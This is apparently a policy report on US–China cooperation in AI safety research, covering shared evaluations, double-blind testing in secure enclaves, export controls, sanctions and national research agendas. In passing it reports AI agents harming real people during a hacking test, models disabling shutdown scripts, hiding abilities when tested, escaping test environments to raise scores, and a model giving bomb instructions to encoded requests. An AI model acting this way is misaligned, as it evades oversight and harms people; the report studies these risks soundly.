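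Researchers can publish the questions, answers and scoring for tests that contain nothing worth hiding, such as those that measure how often a model invents facts or whether it gives worse advice to some groups of people. Bucknall and colleagues point out that countries could gain from working on tests together, because testing a model in many languages takes people who know the languages and cultures. For example, a team in Beijing would notice bad medical advice in Chinese that a team in Boston would miss. Political questions are harder to include because American and Chinese officials are unlikely to agree on, for instance, which answers about Taiwan are biased. A shared test would probably have to leave such questions out.

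Tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or break into computer networks, are much riskier to share. Question writers need to know which parts of the work are difficult, since a model that explains only the easy parts adds little danger. Some of this knowledge is secret, and a leaked set of questions and answers could help would-be attackers.

Elicitation techniques are also sensitive, because they can make a model better at hacking outside the test. Even a test score can help a weapons programme. Its engineers need to know whether each change improved the system, but dangerous abilities are hard for them to measure, for the same reasons they are hard for safety researchers to measure. With a good test, the engineers could compare several versions of a model, keep the one with the highest score and repeat the process. Bucknall and colleagues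 warn that a test could become a "guiding measure" in this way. Both editions of the Singapore Consensus call for tests that predict real behaviour better, but such tests would also be better guides for a weapons programme.

General research on testing is safer to share. For example, researchers in different countries could work together on ways to detect whether a model saw the test questions during training. Bucknall and colleagues also think that testing the systems that monitor a model would be less risky for rivals than testing the model itself. This seems a little optimistic, because such a test produces a record of the attacks the monitor missed, which would be very useful to an attacker. Rivals could share the design of the test but keep those records private.

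Dangerous tests can also go wrong. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) reported that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during a test of their hacking ability. The agents had internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most of its testing about two months later. Bucknall's four risks don't really cover accidents like this, because the harm included under "opportunity" is deliberate. If a similar accident happened in a joint test between rival states, a government whose citizens were attacked might not believe that it was an accident.

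### Where the Singapore Consensus and its source differ

Both editions of the Singapore Consensus cite Bucknall's paper when they count "certain" risk evaluations as a mutual interest, although the paper puts evaluations among the harder areas. The difference is small in the 2025 edition, where Tegmark and colleagues wrote that some research on dangerous capabilities was of mutual interest. Their example was a country or company warning others about a system that criminals around the world could misuse. They added that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, rather than just testing for them, "could be sensitive to share". Testers often can't find a dangerous ability without eliciting it, but the passage effectively advises sharing the finding and being careful with the technique.

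The main report of the 2026 edition omits both the example and the warning. In the corresponding passage, the contributors call better evaluation of dangerous capabilities an area of "shared global interest" and ask for more reliable ways to elicit harmful capabilities. They also recommend that evaluation reports describe the elicitation procedure, but they don't say who should be able to read those reports. The closest equivalent to the old warning is a general exception in the summary for "sensitive intellectual property". That phrase would cover a company's trade secrets, but it isn't how people would normally describe a government's knowledge of biological weapons.

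The contributors give no reason for the change. It probably doesn't reflect a dispute between two groups, since Ben Bucknall contributed to the 2026 edition and Sören Mindermann helped write both editions and Bucknall's paper. The writers may have dropped the warning when they shortened the text. "Shared global interest" could also mean that everyone benefits when good tests exist, which is true even if only a few people may see them. Still, an official who reads only the 2026 edition could take it as encouragement to share elicitation methods with a rival, so the 2025 edition is the better guide on this point.

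### Shared computers and shared software

Some safety experiments need very large models, and few universities can afford the computing power to run them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that states could build a joint computing cluster, both to save money and to test verification mechanisms on a working system. But the chips that run a safety experiment can also train a model for cyberattacks. If the cluster relied on existing national infrastructure, the states might also have to reveal details about it to each other.

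Bucknall and colleagues think a rival would struggle to gain a large advantage from a shared cluster unnoticed, because its partners could see what it was doing. This oversight depends on the partners checking each job, and it doesn't stop a country from applying what it has learned to work on its own computers. The partners could limit the size of each job, which would prevent anyone from training a large model from scratch but would be less effective against retraining a finished model for a harmful purpose, which takes much less computing power. A cluster with advanced American chips would also have to comply with export controls.

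Sharing evaluation software carries less risk. Inspect, from the British institute, and Project Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, are programs that put questions to an AI model and score its answers. The user chooses the questions, so sharing the program need not reveal any secret questions or elicitation techniques. General evaluation software can also help with capabilities research, but so much of it already exists that one more program probably makes little difference.

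Two countries that use the same software can also compare their results more easily. An international network of AI safety institutes has used both programs in a joint exercise, although each came from a single country. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members. China is not one of them, but Chinese researchers can adopt a common way of recording results without joining.

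### What companies keep to themselves

Developers have secrets of their own, and outside testers often want to see them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, set out what each side wants. The main conflicts are these:

| Material | Why developers withhold it | Why testers want it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | They are expensive to produce, and thieves could misuse them | To study what happens inside the model |
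| Design and training methods | Competitors could copy them | To understand why the model behaves as it does |
| Training data | It is costly and may include private or copyrighted material | To check whether the model had already seen similar questions |
| Versions without safeguards | They could do harm if they leaked | To find the most the model can do, and how much the safeguards help |

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that is right, a developer eight months behind could copy a competitor's training methods and get the same performance with half as many chips. This would matter especially to Chinese developers, who have trouble getting the most advanced chips.

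Some of this secrecy protects neither national security nor trade secrets. A company may hide its training data to avoid copyright claims. It may also prefer to be vague about which version of a model the testers saw, because the version that does best in a safety test might not be the one that customers like best. The developer could tell testers what they need to know about versions without revealing any secrets, by giving each version an arbitrary identification number and letting testers confirm that the public was using the one they tested.

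Companies also have to keep the details of their own security confidential, even if countries agree on a standard for protecting model weights.

Models that companies use only internally are the hardest case. According to the 2026 edition, developers use their most capable models internally first, without outside oversight. A rival government would probably most like to know about these models, and the contributors think the lack of information could hinder international agreements. They propose secure systems that would notify outside authorities when internal use crosses a threshold set by regulation. The notice would presumably go to the developer's own government, which might not share it with a rival.

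### Sharing a result or a warning

A country can publish the result of a test but keep the questions and elicitation techniques secret. For example, it could announce that a model had crossed an agreed threshold for hacking ability. Other developers could then strengthen their safeguards, while a weapons programme would learn little about how to copy the test.

Outsiders can't easily check the result of a secret test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) mentions a developer that tried 27 private versions of its models on a popular public leaderboard and published only the best score. Such selective reporting would be even harder to notice if the test itself were secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne suggest that an independent body could inspect testers' methods and accredit those that meet its standards. They would also let secrecy depend on the subject, with more openness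 about a test for bias than about one for weapons knowledge. Rival governments would each have to trust the accreditation body, which may be almost as hard as trusting the test.

Keeping test methods secret from a model's developer can also make the test worse, because developers usually know their own models best. After the evaluation group METR, then part of ARC, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach.

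Warnings are useful when other developers are likely to have the same problem. Tegmark and colleagues describe a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users wrote their requests in code, a weakness researchers discovered only after its release. Someone who finds such a weakness could tell other developers to check for it without passing on any of the dangerous answers.

A warning that is specific enough for developers to act on may also be specific enough for attackers. Software companies often deal with this by telling the affected developer privately and publishing the flaw once it is fixed. This is risky between rival states, because a government that receives a private warning could use the weakness before others fix it. Private warnings work best for dangers that neither government wants, such as help for terrorists. A warning also has to be believable. If an American company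 announces that a Chinese competitor's free model is dangerous, people in Beijing may reasonably suspect that the company wants to protect its sales.

### How double-blind testing works

Both editions of the Singapore Consensus call for double-blind tests, in which the evaluator can't see the model's weights and the developer can't see the test. Today outside evaluators usually send their questions to a model on the developer's computers, where the developer could record them. Some developers promise certain customers that they won't keep such records, but an evaluator can't check this.

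A developer that has seen the test questions can train its model on them, even by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. A developer could also cheat deliberately. Some Volkswagen cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and reduced the emission controls at other times. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue that the company might not have managed this if it had known less about the test.

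They define the problem with sets. Let *P* be the information that one side wants to keep private, and *R* the information that it needs from the other side. There is a mutual privacy problem if both of these overlaps contain something:

*P*(developer) ∩ *R*(evaluator) and *P*(evaluator) ∩ *R*(developer)

The first overlap might contain the model's weights, and the second might contain the test questions. A developer doesn't usually need to read the questions, but it does need to know that the evaluator is following the agreed rules and not, for example, trying to copy the model. The easiest way to check is to watch the test, which could reveal the questions. Double-blind testing tries to provide that assurance in another way.

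Trask and colleagues do this with confidential computing. The model and the test meet in a secure enclave, a part of the computer that even its owner can't read. Their procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares its model and the software that runs it. The evaluator prepares the questions and the software that asks them.
2. One of them rents a computer with an enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
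3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation of the software it is running, and checks that this is the software they agreed on.
4. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each can supply a dummy model or a dummy test for the other to practise with.
5. Each side uploads its real material. It can black out parts of its code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and decides whether to approve it. The enclave's software confirms that the blacked-out parts use only operations from an agreed list.
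7. Once both sides have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both of them, as they have chosen.

The agreed list lets each side accept code that it can't fully read. A developer's software may reveal how its model works, but the software consists of many simple operations, such as addition and multiplication. If none of the operations on the list can send data out of the enclave, the hidden code can't pass the test questions to the developer. The result still leaves the enclave, so the developer would want to limit how much information the result can contain.

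### Two trials

The British institute's pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined used public stand-ins for a secret model and a secret test. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe how the three organisations tested GPT-2, an old public model, with public questions about biology. Once the material was in the enclave, the evaluation took less than two hours, though according to Trask and colleagues it used only five rows of the dataset. The pilot wasn't fully double-blind, since Anthropic could see the evaluation code and the institute could see the model's architecture.

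In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that Google's customers could already use, with test material that really was private. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with questions that the industry group MLCommons had kept in reserve and that no model had processed. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran its own test, with private questions about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the software that managed both tests as the product of nearly a decade of work.

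Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google or OpenMined, explain how they ran the trial but don't give the model's scores. Encryption slows the chips by less than 5%, so computing power is not the main obstacle. Legal agreements and code reviews took more effort.

The trial still required AVERI to trust Google a good deal. Some of the software that ran the model was Google's own, and rewriting it with openly available code would have taken too much work, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it or confine it to an agreed list of operations, but accepted this. The enclave also ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and checked the attestation. An enclave should protect its users from a dishonest cloud company, provided the company doesn't conspire with the chip's manufacturer, but here Google was both the cloud company and the developer of the model being tested. The arrangement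 is good protection against questions leaking into training data by accident, but it would be less convincing if the evaluator thought the developer might cheat.

### Double-blind testing between rivals

Rival states would have to assume that the other side might cheat. A Chinese evaluator who used the same arrangement would depend on Google for the cloud and on Intel and NVIDIA for the chips, all American companies. An American evaluator would have the same worry about a Chinese cloud.

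Open software would partly help with this. If building a program from its public source code always produces an identical copy, both countries can build it themselves and check that the enclave is running the same version. But the code closest to the chip is usually secret, so users have to trust the manufacturer. Trask and colleagues find this acceptable partly because every customer gets the same code, which makes it hard for a cloud company to target a particular customer. That is less reassuring when the possible attacker is a government that could pressure the manufacturer.

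The two sides could instead give both the model and the test to a neutral intermediary, which would tell each side only what it is entitled to know. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne point out that this needs no new technology, but that developers would have to give up some control. Singapore is an obvious candidate, since researchers from both countries already meet there. But an organisation that held American and Chinese models as well as secret weapons tests would be a major target for foreign intelligence services.

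Double-blind testing works well for evaluations with a fixed list of questions, which can include secret elicitation prompts. It is harder to use when an expert probes a model for weaknesses and chooses each question after reading the last answer, because the two sides can't review everything in advance. The 2026 trial needed only one AI chip, but the largest models need many, and Trask and colleagues have not yet extended the method to them.

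If engineers can solve these problems, each rival could check whether the other tested its models properly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes hardware that could confirm that a test ran on the right model and that a developer repeated its tests at regular intervals during training. Neither side would need to see the other's model or test questions.

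## Laws and institutional rules that limit joint research

A project can carry little technical risk and still break a law. For example, two university researchers, one in Boston and one in Beijing, might want to build a filter that removes weapons-related text from English and Chinese training data. Filters are among the easiest items on the Singapore list to share, but the researchers would still have to deal with export controls in both countries, sanctions lists, grant conditions, data laws and their employers' rules.

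### What American export controls cover

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of technology and software as well as goods, so emailing code to Beijing can count as an export. The rules don't apply to material that is already public or to the results of "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national-security reasons.

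Researchers can easily lose the exemption for fundamental research. It covers what a project produces, but not controlled material supplied to start it. If an American company lends the team an unpublished filter, the exemption doesn't cover the loan. If the company can also veto publication, the team's results may lose their protection. A short review to remove the company's trade secrets doesn't remove the exemption.

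A team that loses the exemption doesn't always need a licence. It can send much ordinary unpublished software to a Chinese university without one, unless the university is on a blacklist or the use is military. But unpublished technology for producing certain pathogens does need a licence, which matters to anyone collecting examples of dangerous biology for a filter to catch.

US export controls also apply to joint research inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, unless that person is a permanent resident. A laboratory in Boston may therefore need the same licence to share the technology with a Chinese doctoral student working there as with a colleague in Beijing.

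The rules for AI models themselves are less settled. A January 2025 regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced closed models. BIS has formally repealed it, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). The government can still restrict a model by letter. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

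The Commerce Department has often used such letters to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. Applying one to every foreign person in the world was new, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Lawyers also dispute whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes BIS's statement that potential access to controlled technology is not a "release" of it. Anthropic complied within hours, so foreign members of a joint project that depended on either model would have lost access that night. The filter team would do better to use small open models.

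A separate rule on computing power has been in force since 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it wants to stop Chinese users from getting around chip restrictions by renting the chips remotely in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The filter experiments are probably too small for this to matter. But the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, except for companies headquartered in the United States. A joint computing cluster on neutral ground in Singapore would therefore be harder to set up than a few months earlier.

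### Sanctions lists and the NeurIPS dispute

Hundreds of Chinese companies and universities are on American trade blacklists, according to Baptista in Reuters. One of these, the Commerce Department's Entity List, mainly restricts what Americans may send to an organisation. Huawei, one of whose employees contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, has been on it since 2019, and Beihang University in Beijing since 2001. The controls don't cover public material, so an American can discuss published work with researchers at either. The Treasury's much stricter list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) bars Americans from almost all dealings with the people and organisations on it.

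In March 2026, a new handbook for NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, tied submissions to US sanctions. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that the rule would bar papers from a range of Chinese technology groups. The organisers withdrew the rule four days later. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) said a miscommunication with its lawyers had led it to link to a sanctions tool much broader than the law required.

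The corrected policy, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) and people who represent or are affiliated with them. It still wrongly places the US sanctions office in the State Department rather than the Treasury. It also treats peer review as a forbidden service to SDNs, although according to Caixin Global, the office's 2004 guidance allowed peer review and left it unclear whether co-authorship with a sanctioned party was allowed. Researchers without a legal department will probably have more trouble with the rules than the organisers of this major conference did.

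The apology didn't repair the damage. In its *Statement* (2026), the China Association for Science and Technology ended travel funding for NeurIPS and stopped counting the conference's 2026 papers as representative achievements in applications for its own projects. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that some Chinese scientists refused invitations to help oversee peer review, and describes a push for a parallel research system independent of the United States. The filter team could still submit a paper to NeurIPS, but the paper would now do less for the Beijing researcher's career.

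### Grants and universities

Researchers who apply for US federal funding for their side of a joint project must disclose their foreign appointments and funding. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 excludes members of "malign" foreign talent programmes from federally funded research, but it also protects publication and open, reciprocal exchange of scientific information that no other law controls. Universities that receive National Science Foundation money must report gifts and contracts worth $50,000 or more from China. Since 2011, a stricter rule has generally barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China.

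Some members of Congress want much stricter limits. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would have barred Americans from doing AI research in China or with many Chinese organisations. The SAFE Research Act would have denied federal science funding to researchers who, in the previous five years, had worked with institutions tied to a "hostile" country, including on joint papers. The House of Representatives added it to a defence bill in September 2025, but the final version left it out. Neither proposal had become law by the end of 2025. Because the SAFE Research Act would have covered past collaborations, though, a cautious researcher might avoid a legal collaboration today in case a later law penalises it.

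Universities add their own checks. According to guidance described by Bucknall and colleagues, academics should consider how others could misuse the research, whether a partner has military links, and whether the partner or the technology is on a government list. Bucknall and colleagues add that few of these checks consider the details of a particular technology. A filter that makes models safer and a tool for attacking models could therefore go through much the same procedure.

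### China's draft controls

China's technology export rules cover transfers made through technical cooperation, according to the law firm Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023). The government bans the export of some technologies, requires licences for others, and asks exporters to register contracts for the rest.

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the banned and licensed categories. Technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt. Rong (2026), in *No Escape: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, describes the proposed limits for large models. A model's core technology would need a licence if the model met any one of these conditions:

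- training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world

The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained were about 1/290 of the size limit, so similar experiments in Beijing should fall well below it. But the rules can cover a model of any size because of its training data. According to Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, the draft would ban the export of models trained on what the state classes as "core data" and require licences for those trained on "important data" (*What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?*, 2026).

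Unlike sharing something already public, releasing the filter as open source for the first time would be an export if it used a restricted technology. Xie and Huang (2026), in *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revision of the Export Catalogue*, report that such releases would get automatic licences, approved more or less on filing, as would joint research that uses overseas resources and work on international standards. Foreigners could also keep using restricted Chinese models through apps and programming interfaces, because no technology would leave China.

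Until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. They must name the recipient and state the technology's purpose and expected value. According to the ministry's answers, reprinted by JRJ (2026), they must also judge for themselves whether their technology is covered. Yuyuan Tantian reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week and then released or licensed their technology abroad. This is encouraging, but both are leading companies, and a university laboratory may find it harder to tell whether the rules cover its work.

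### Data rules

China's data laws apply even if the software can be exported freely. Since March 2024, data from academic cooperation has needed no export security assessment as long as it contains no personal information or important data. A list of Chinese search terms should easily qualify for this exemption. A large sample of web pages is less likely to qualify, because it probably contains names and contact details, and officials may regard some material about pathogens or infrastructure as important data. The Beijing researcher could instead run the filter in China and send back only the error rates.

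Since April 2025, the United States has restricted transfers to China of bulk sensitive personal data, including health and genetic records. The rule does not cover information already available in widely distributed media, so it should affect the sharing of public web text much less than the sharing of hospital records.

### The filter project, part by part

The table shows how these rules would probably apply. The Chinese column assumes that Beijing adopts the October draft unchanged.

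| Part of the project | American rules | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing published filters and reusing their code | Free | Free |
| Writing a new filter together and publishing it | Free if no sponsor can veto publication | Free, or an automatic licence if the draft covers the method |
| Exchanging lists of search terms | Free if the team will publish them | Free |
| Borrowing a company's unpublished filter | Usually free, but needs a licence if the recipient is on the Entity List | Licence if the draft covers it |
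| Sharing unpublished laboratory methods for dangerous pathogens | Licence for listed pathogens | Barred for pathogen technology in the draft |
| Testing the filter with AI that generates malicious code | May need a licence | Barred if the AI technology leaves China |
| Adding a partner on the SDN list | Barred | No equivalent rule in the draft |

A joint team could do most of the useful work without legal restriction if it chose its partners carefully, started from public text and code, and refused funding that gave the funder a veto over publication. It might have to work without the best filters, which companies may keep private. Company engineers usually sign confidentiality agreements, so an employer can stop them from sharing a filter even if both governments would allow it.

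### Security and the cost of caution

The security argument for limiting joint research starts with the risk of theft. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets while secretly working with two companies in China. A judge later dismissed the economic espionage charges and sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison, according to an Associated Press story, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026). In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Ding. The case shows that theft is a real danger and supports protecting company secrets, but it is a weak argument for restricting university research that anyone will be able to read.

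A better argument for controlling powerful models comes from Loveless, who writes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a leading model is exactly the kind of dual-use technology they are for. The two governments' fears partly overlap, since China's ministry reasons similarly about AI that generates malicious code, which it fears could reach terrorists or other hostile groups.

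Broad controls can still fail to stop the people they target. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that users don't usually have to state their nationality to open an online account, and that an American could forward a model's answers to a foreigner. Controls also do little to restrict weights that anyone can already download. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

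The harm to safety research is hard to measure because there is no record of projects that researchers were afraid to propose. The NeurIPS dispute is the clearest evidence of a chilling effect, and it came from a mistaken reading of the law. Uncertainty about what the law allows is probably much of the problem. A researcher who can't afford a lawyer will find it easier to choose a partner in London than to work out whether working with one in Beijing is legal. The Commerce Department could help by listing some kinds of safety research that need no licence, much as China's draft lists activities that get automatic approval.

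Clearer guidance would help less with verification hardware, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the safest areas for rivals to share. The Chinese draft covers the design of AI chips and the fast connections between them, and the United States restricts advanced chips and the technology behind them. A joint project on secure AI chips might therefore need permission from both governments, which two universities would not need to build a filter.

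## Chinese and Western research agendas compared

Export controls and sanctions lists hardly affect coordination, in which each country pays its own researchers. But coordination does require governments to want similar research, and the documents that they and their institutes publish give some idea of what they want.

### What Chinese bodies ask for

TC260, a committee that writes national cybersecurity standards, drew up China's most detailed official list of AI risks under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. It published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and has revised it every September since, most recently on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is voluntary, and is more a catalogue of risks and countermeasures than a research programme. But regulators may use it as a benchmark,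 as the law scholar Wen Yuheng explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), so Chinese companies and laboratories have good reason to read it.

The committee has become more specific about loss of control with each version. In 2024 it wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtains resources, copies itself and seeks power. In 2025 it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a new principle of "preventing loss of control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

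TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes as current some dangers that earlier versions placed in the future. The committee cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to get a better score. It also sees signs that AI is starting to speed up its own improvement, and wants people to watch whether this outruns human foresight and control. These worries are very similar to those that moved up the Singapore list in 2026.

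Other parts of the framework would be unusual in most Western agendas. TC260 treats illegal output as a safety problem and counts other countries' export controls among the threats to the AI supply chain. It also calls innovation the first priority, though it gives development and safety equal weight in the same sentence.

TC260 has a working group to turn such concerns into standards. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and sits on the Singapore steering committee. One of its vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that at the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring ways to recognise other countries' test results. TC260's priorities for 2026 include agent safety, guardrails and services that imitate people. TC260 has also published a 90-page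 report on agents that maps 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI in July 2025, is the Chinese document most like a Western developer's safety framework. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. It sets "red lines" that a model should not cross and lower "yellow lines" that call for more precautions. The laboratory then tested leading models for abilities such as self-replication and strategic deception, and found none that crossed a red line.

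Concordia AI now runs its own monitoring platform. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but those against loss of control were stagnating. Its *AI Safety in China* reports that by August Concordia's risk scores had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Because Concordia is independent, its priorities are weaker evidence of what the Chinese government wants than those of the state-backed laboratory.

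China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading Chinese institutions launched at the French AI summit in February 2025 (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025)). Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its emergence a pivotal moment but add that it faces substantial challenges at home. The association is a network of existing institutions, which makes it hard to separate its agenda from theirs. It has at least given severe risks a prominent platform. At a plenary session the association hosted at China's main AI conference in 2025, the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Concordia AI's *Special Edition*).

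China's spending is much harder to find out. The National Natural Science Foundation, the main state funder of basic research, has a programme on explainable and general-purpose AI methods. This overlaps with interpretability but aims for better AI as well as safer AI. The Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for better AI laws, standards and ethical rules, in a passage that is mostly about spreading AI through the economy. The proposals give no figure for safety research.

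Charitable donations probably don't fill the funding gap. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan in donations in 2023, just under a tenth of the total, but nobody has worked out how much of that went to AI safety. Nick Corvino, who writes about China's AI safety researchers, says the independent ones have "basically no money".

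### What Western governments pay for

The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. It is mainly a plan for winning the AI race, but it includes a short section on research into interpretability, control and robustness. It calls for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead a programme with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the former US AI Safety Institute. The plan's reason is that armed forces can't easily rely on a system if nobody can predict what it will do. It sets no budget for this work.

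CAISI concentrates on security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The plan also requires it to examine Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions as those built on leading American models. Congress gave the centre's predecessor up to $10 million in 2024.

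Britain's AI Security Institute has much more money, about £66 million a year. Its 2025 research agenda covers cyber and biological misuse, crime, autonomous systems and AI's influence on people, as well as safeguards, control and alignment. It also leads the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on keeping AI systems to their developers' intentions. The project started with £15 million in July 2025 and had £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first 60 grants. Some of that money comes from companies, including OpenAI, whose models the research is meant to make safer.

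The Canadian government has set aside C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute, including C$27 million for a research programme at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. The EU funds research that helps it enforce its AI Act. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for work on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

These sums are small by the standards of the AI industry. The British institute's annual budget would buy roughly 3,000 high-end AI chips at $30,000 each, far fewer than developers use to train a leading model.

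### The agendas side by side

The American column in the table covers federal plans and CAISI's work, and leaves out research that companies pay for themselves.

| Topic | China | United States | UK, Canada and EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | National standards, state-backed tests | Tests for national-security risks, including in Chinese models | British tests of leading models; EU contracts for risk tests |
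| Robustness | On TC260's list of weaknesses | Part of the DARPA-led programme | British research on safeguards |
| Interpretability | On TC260's list; programme on explainable AI | Part of the DARPA-led programme | Eligible for Alignment Project grants |
| Alignment | On TC260's list | No separate programme in the 2025 plan | Main subject of the Alignment Project |
| Monitoring | Guidelines on detecting and stopping improper behaviour by agents | Part of the DARPA-led programme, under "control" | British research on control |
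| Loss of control | A principle of the national framework since 2025 | Absent by name from the 2025 plan | British research; EU contracts |
| Biological and cyber misuse | Cyberattacks prominent; regulator has raised biological risks | CAISI's main focus | A main focus of the British institute; EU contracts |
| Content control | Central | Federal purchases of "unbiased" models; tests for Chinese propaganda | Mainly criminal content in the British agenda |
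| Open-weight models | Support, with warnings about removable safeguards | Strong support | British research on safeguards that survive retraining |

The agendas overlap most on testing, robustness and cyberattacks. TC260 worries, much as an American or British official might, that AI lets unskilled people carry out complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that defences built on fixed rules will stop working.

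Chinese officials have listed loss of control over AI as a risk in a national framework, and President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". The American federal plan doesn't name this risk. China doesn't necessarily do more research on the problem, because American companies do a lot of their own that a federal plan doesn't show, and a Chinese framework can list a risk without anyone paying to study it.

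Only the British-led coalition has a large public fund for alignment research. The American and Chinese governments both treat some alignment problems as reliability problems, so they may fund similar work under another name.

Both Beijing and Washington support open-weight models, though TC260 criticizes both open and closed models. It raises the familiar problem that safeguards can be removed from open models, and objects that a closed model's developer designs the safeguards alone, which makes them hard for outsiders to audit. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, had already found growing concern about the abuse of open models in the previous version of TC260's document.

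This difference in openness also affects which models each country can test. Anyone can download many of the best Chinese models, and when the British institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in August 2026, the model got around the test's restrictions. Chinese testers can't examine the inside of Anthropic's Mythos, which China's state security minister has described as a serious potential risk to the country's critical infrastructure. Both countries want better tests of dangerous models, but without internal access China can't run the most thorough tests on the models it worries about most.

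### Shared words, different aims

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. On the cover page of TC260's framework, the official English version translates it as "safety" in the title and "cybersecurity" in the committee's name. Ding's *ChinAI #343* calls a report from the state research academy CAICT a "Safety/Security" report to cover both meanings. A Western reader therefore can't tell from the name of a Chinese AI *anquan* programme whether it funds research on deceptive models, defences against hackers or both.

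English distinguishes "safety" from "security". In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on freedom of speech. The US institute also dropped "safety" from its name. Both changes signalled a move towards national security and crime. The two British names can have the same translation in ordinary Chinese.

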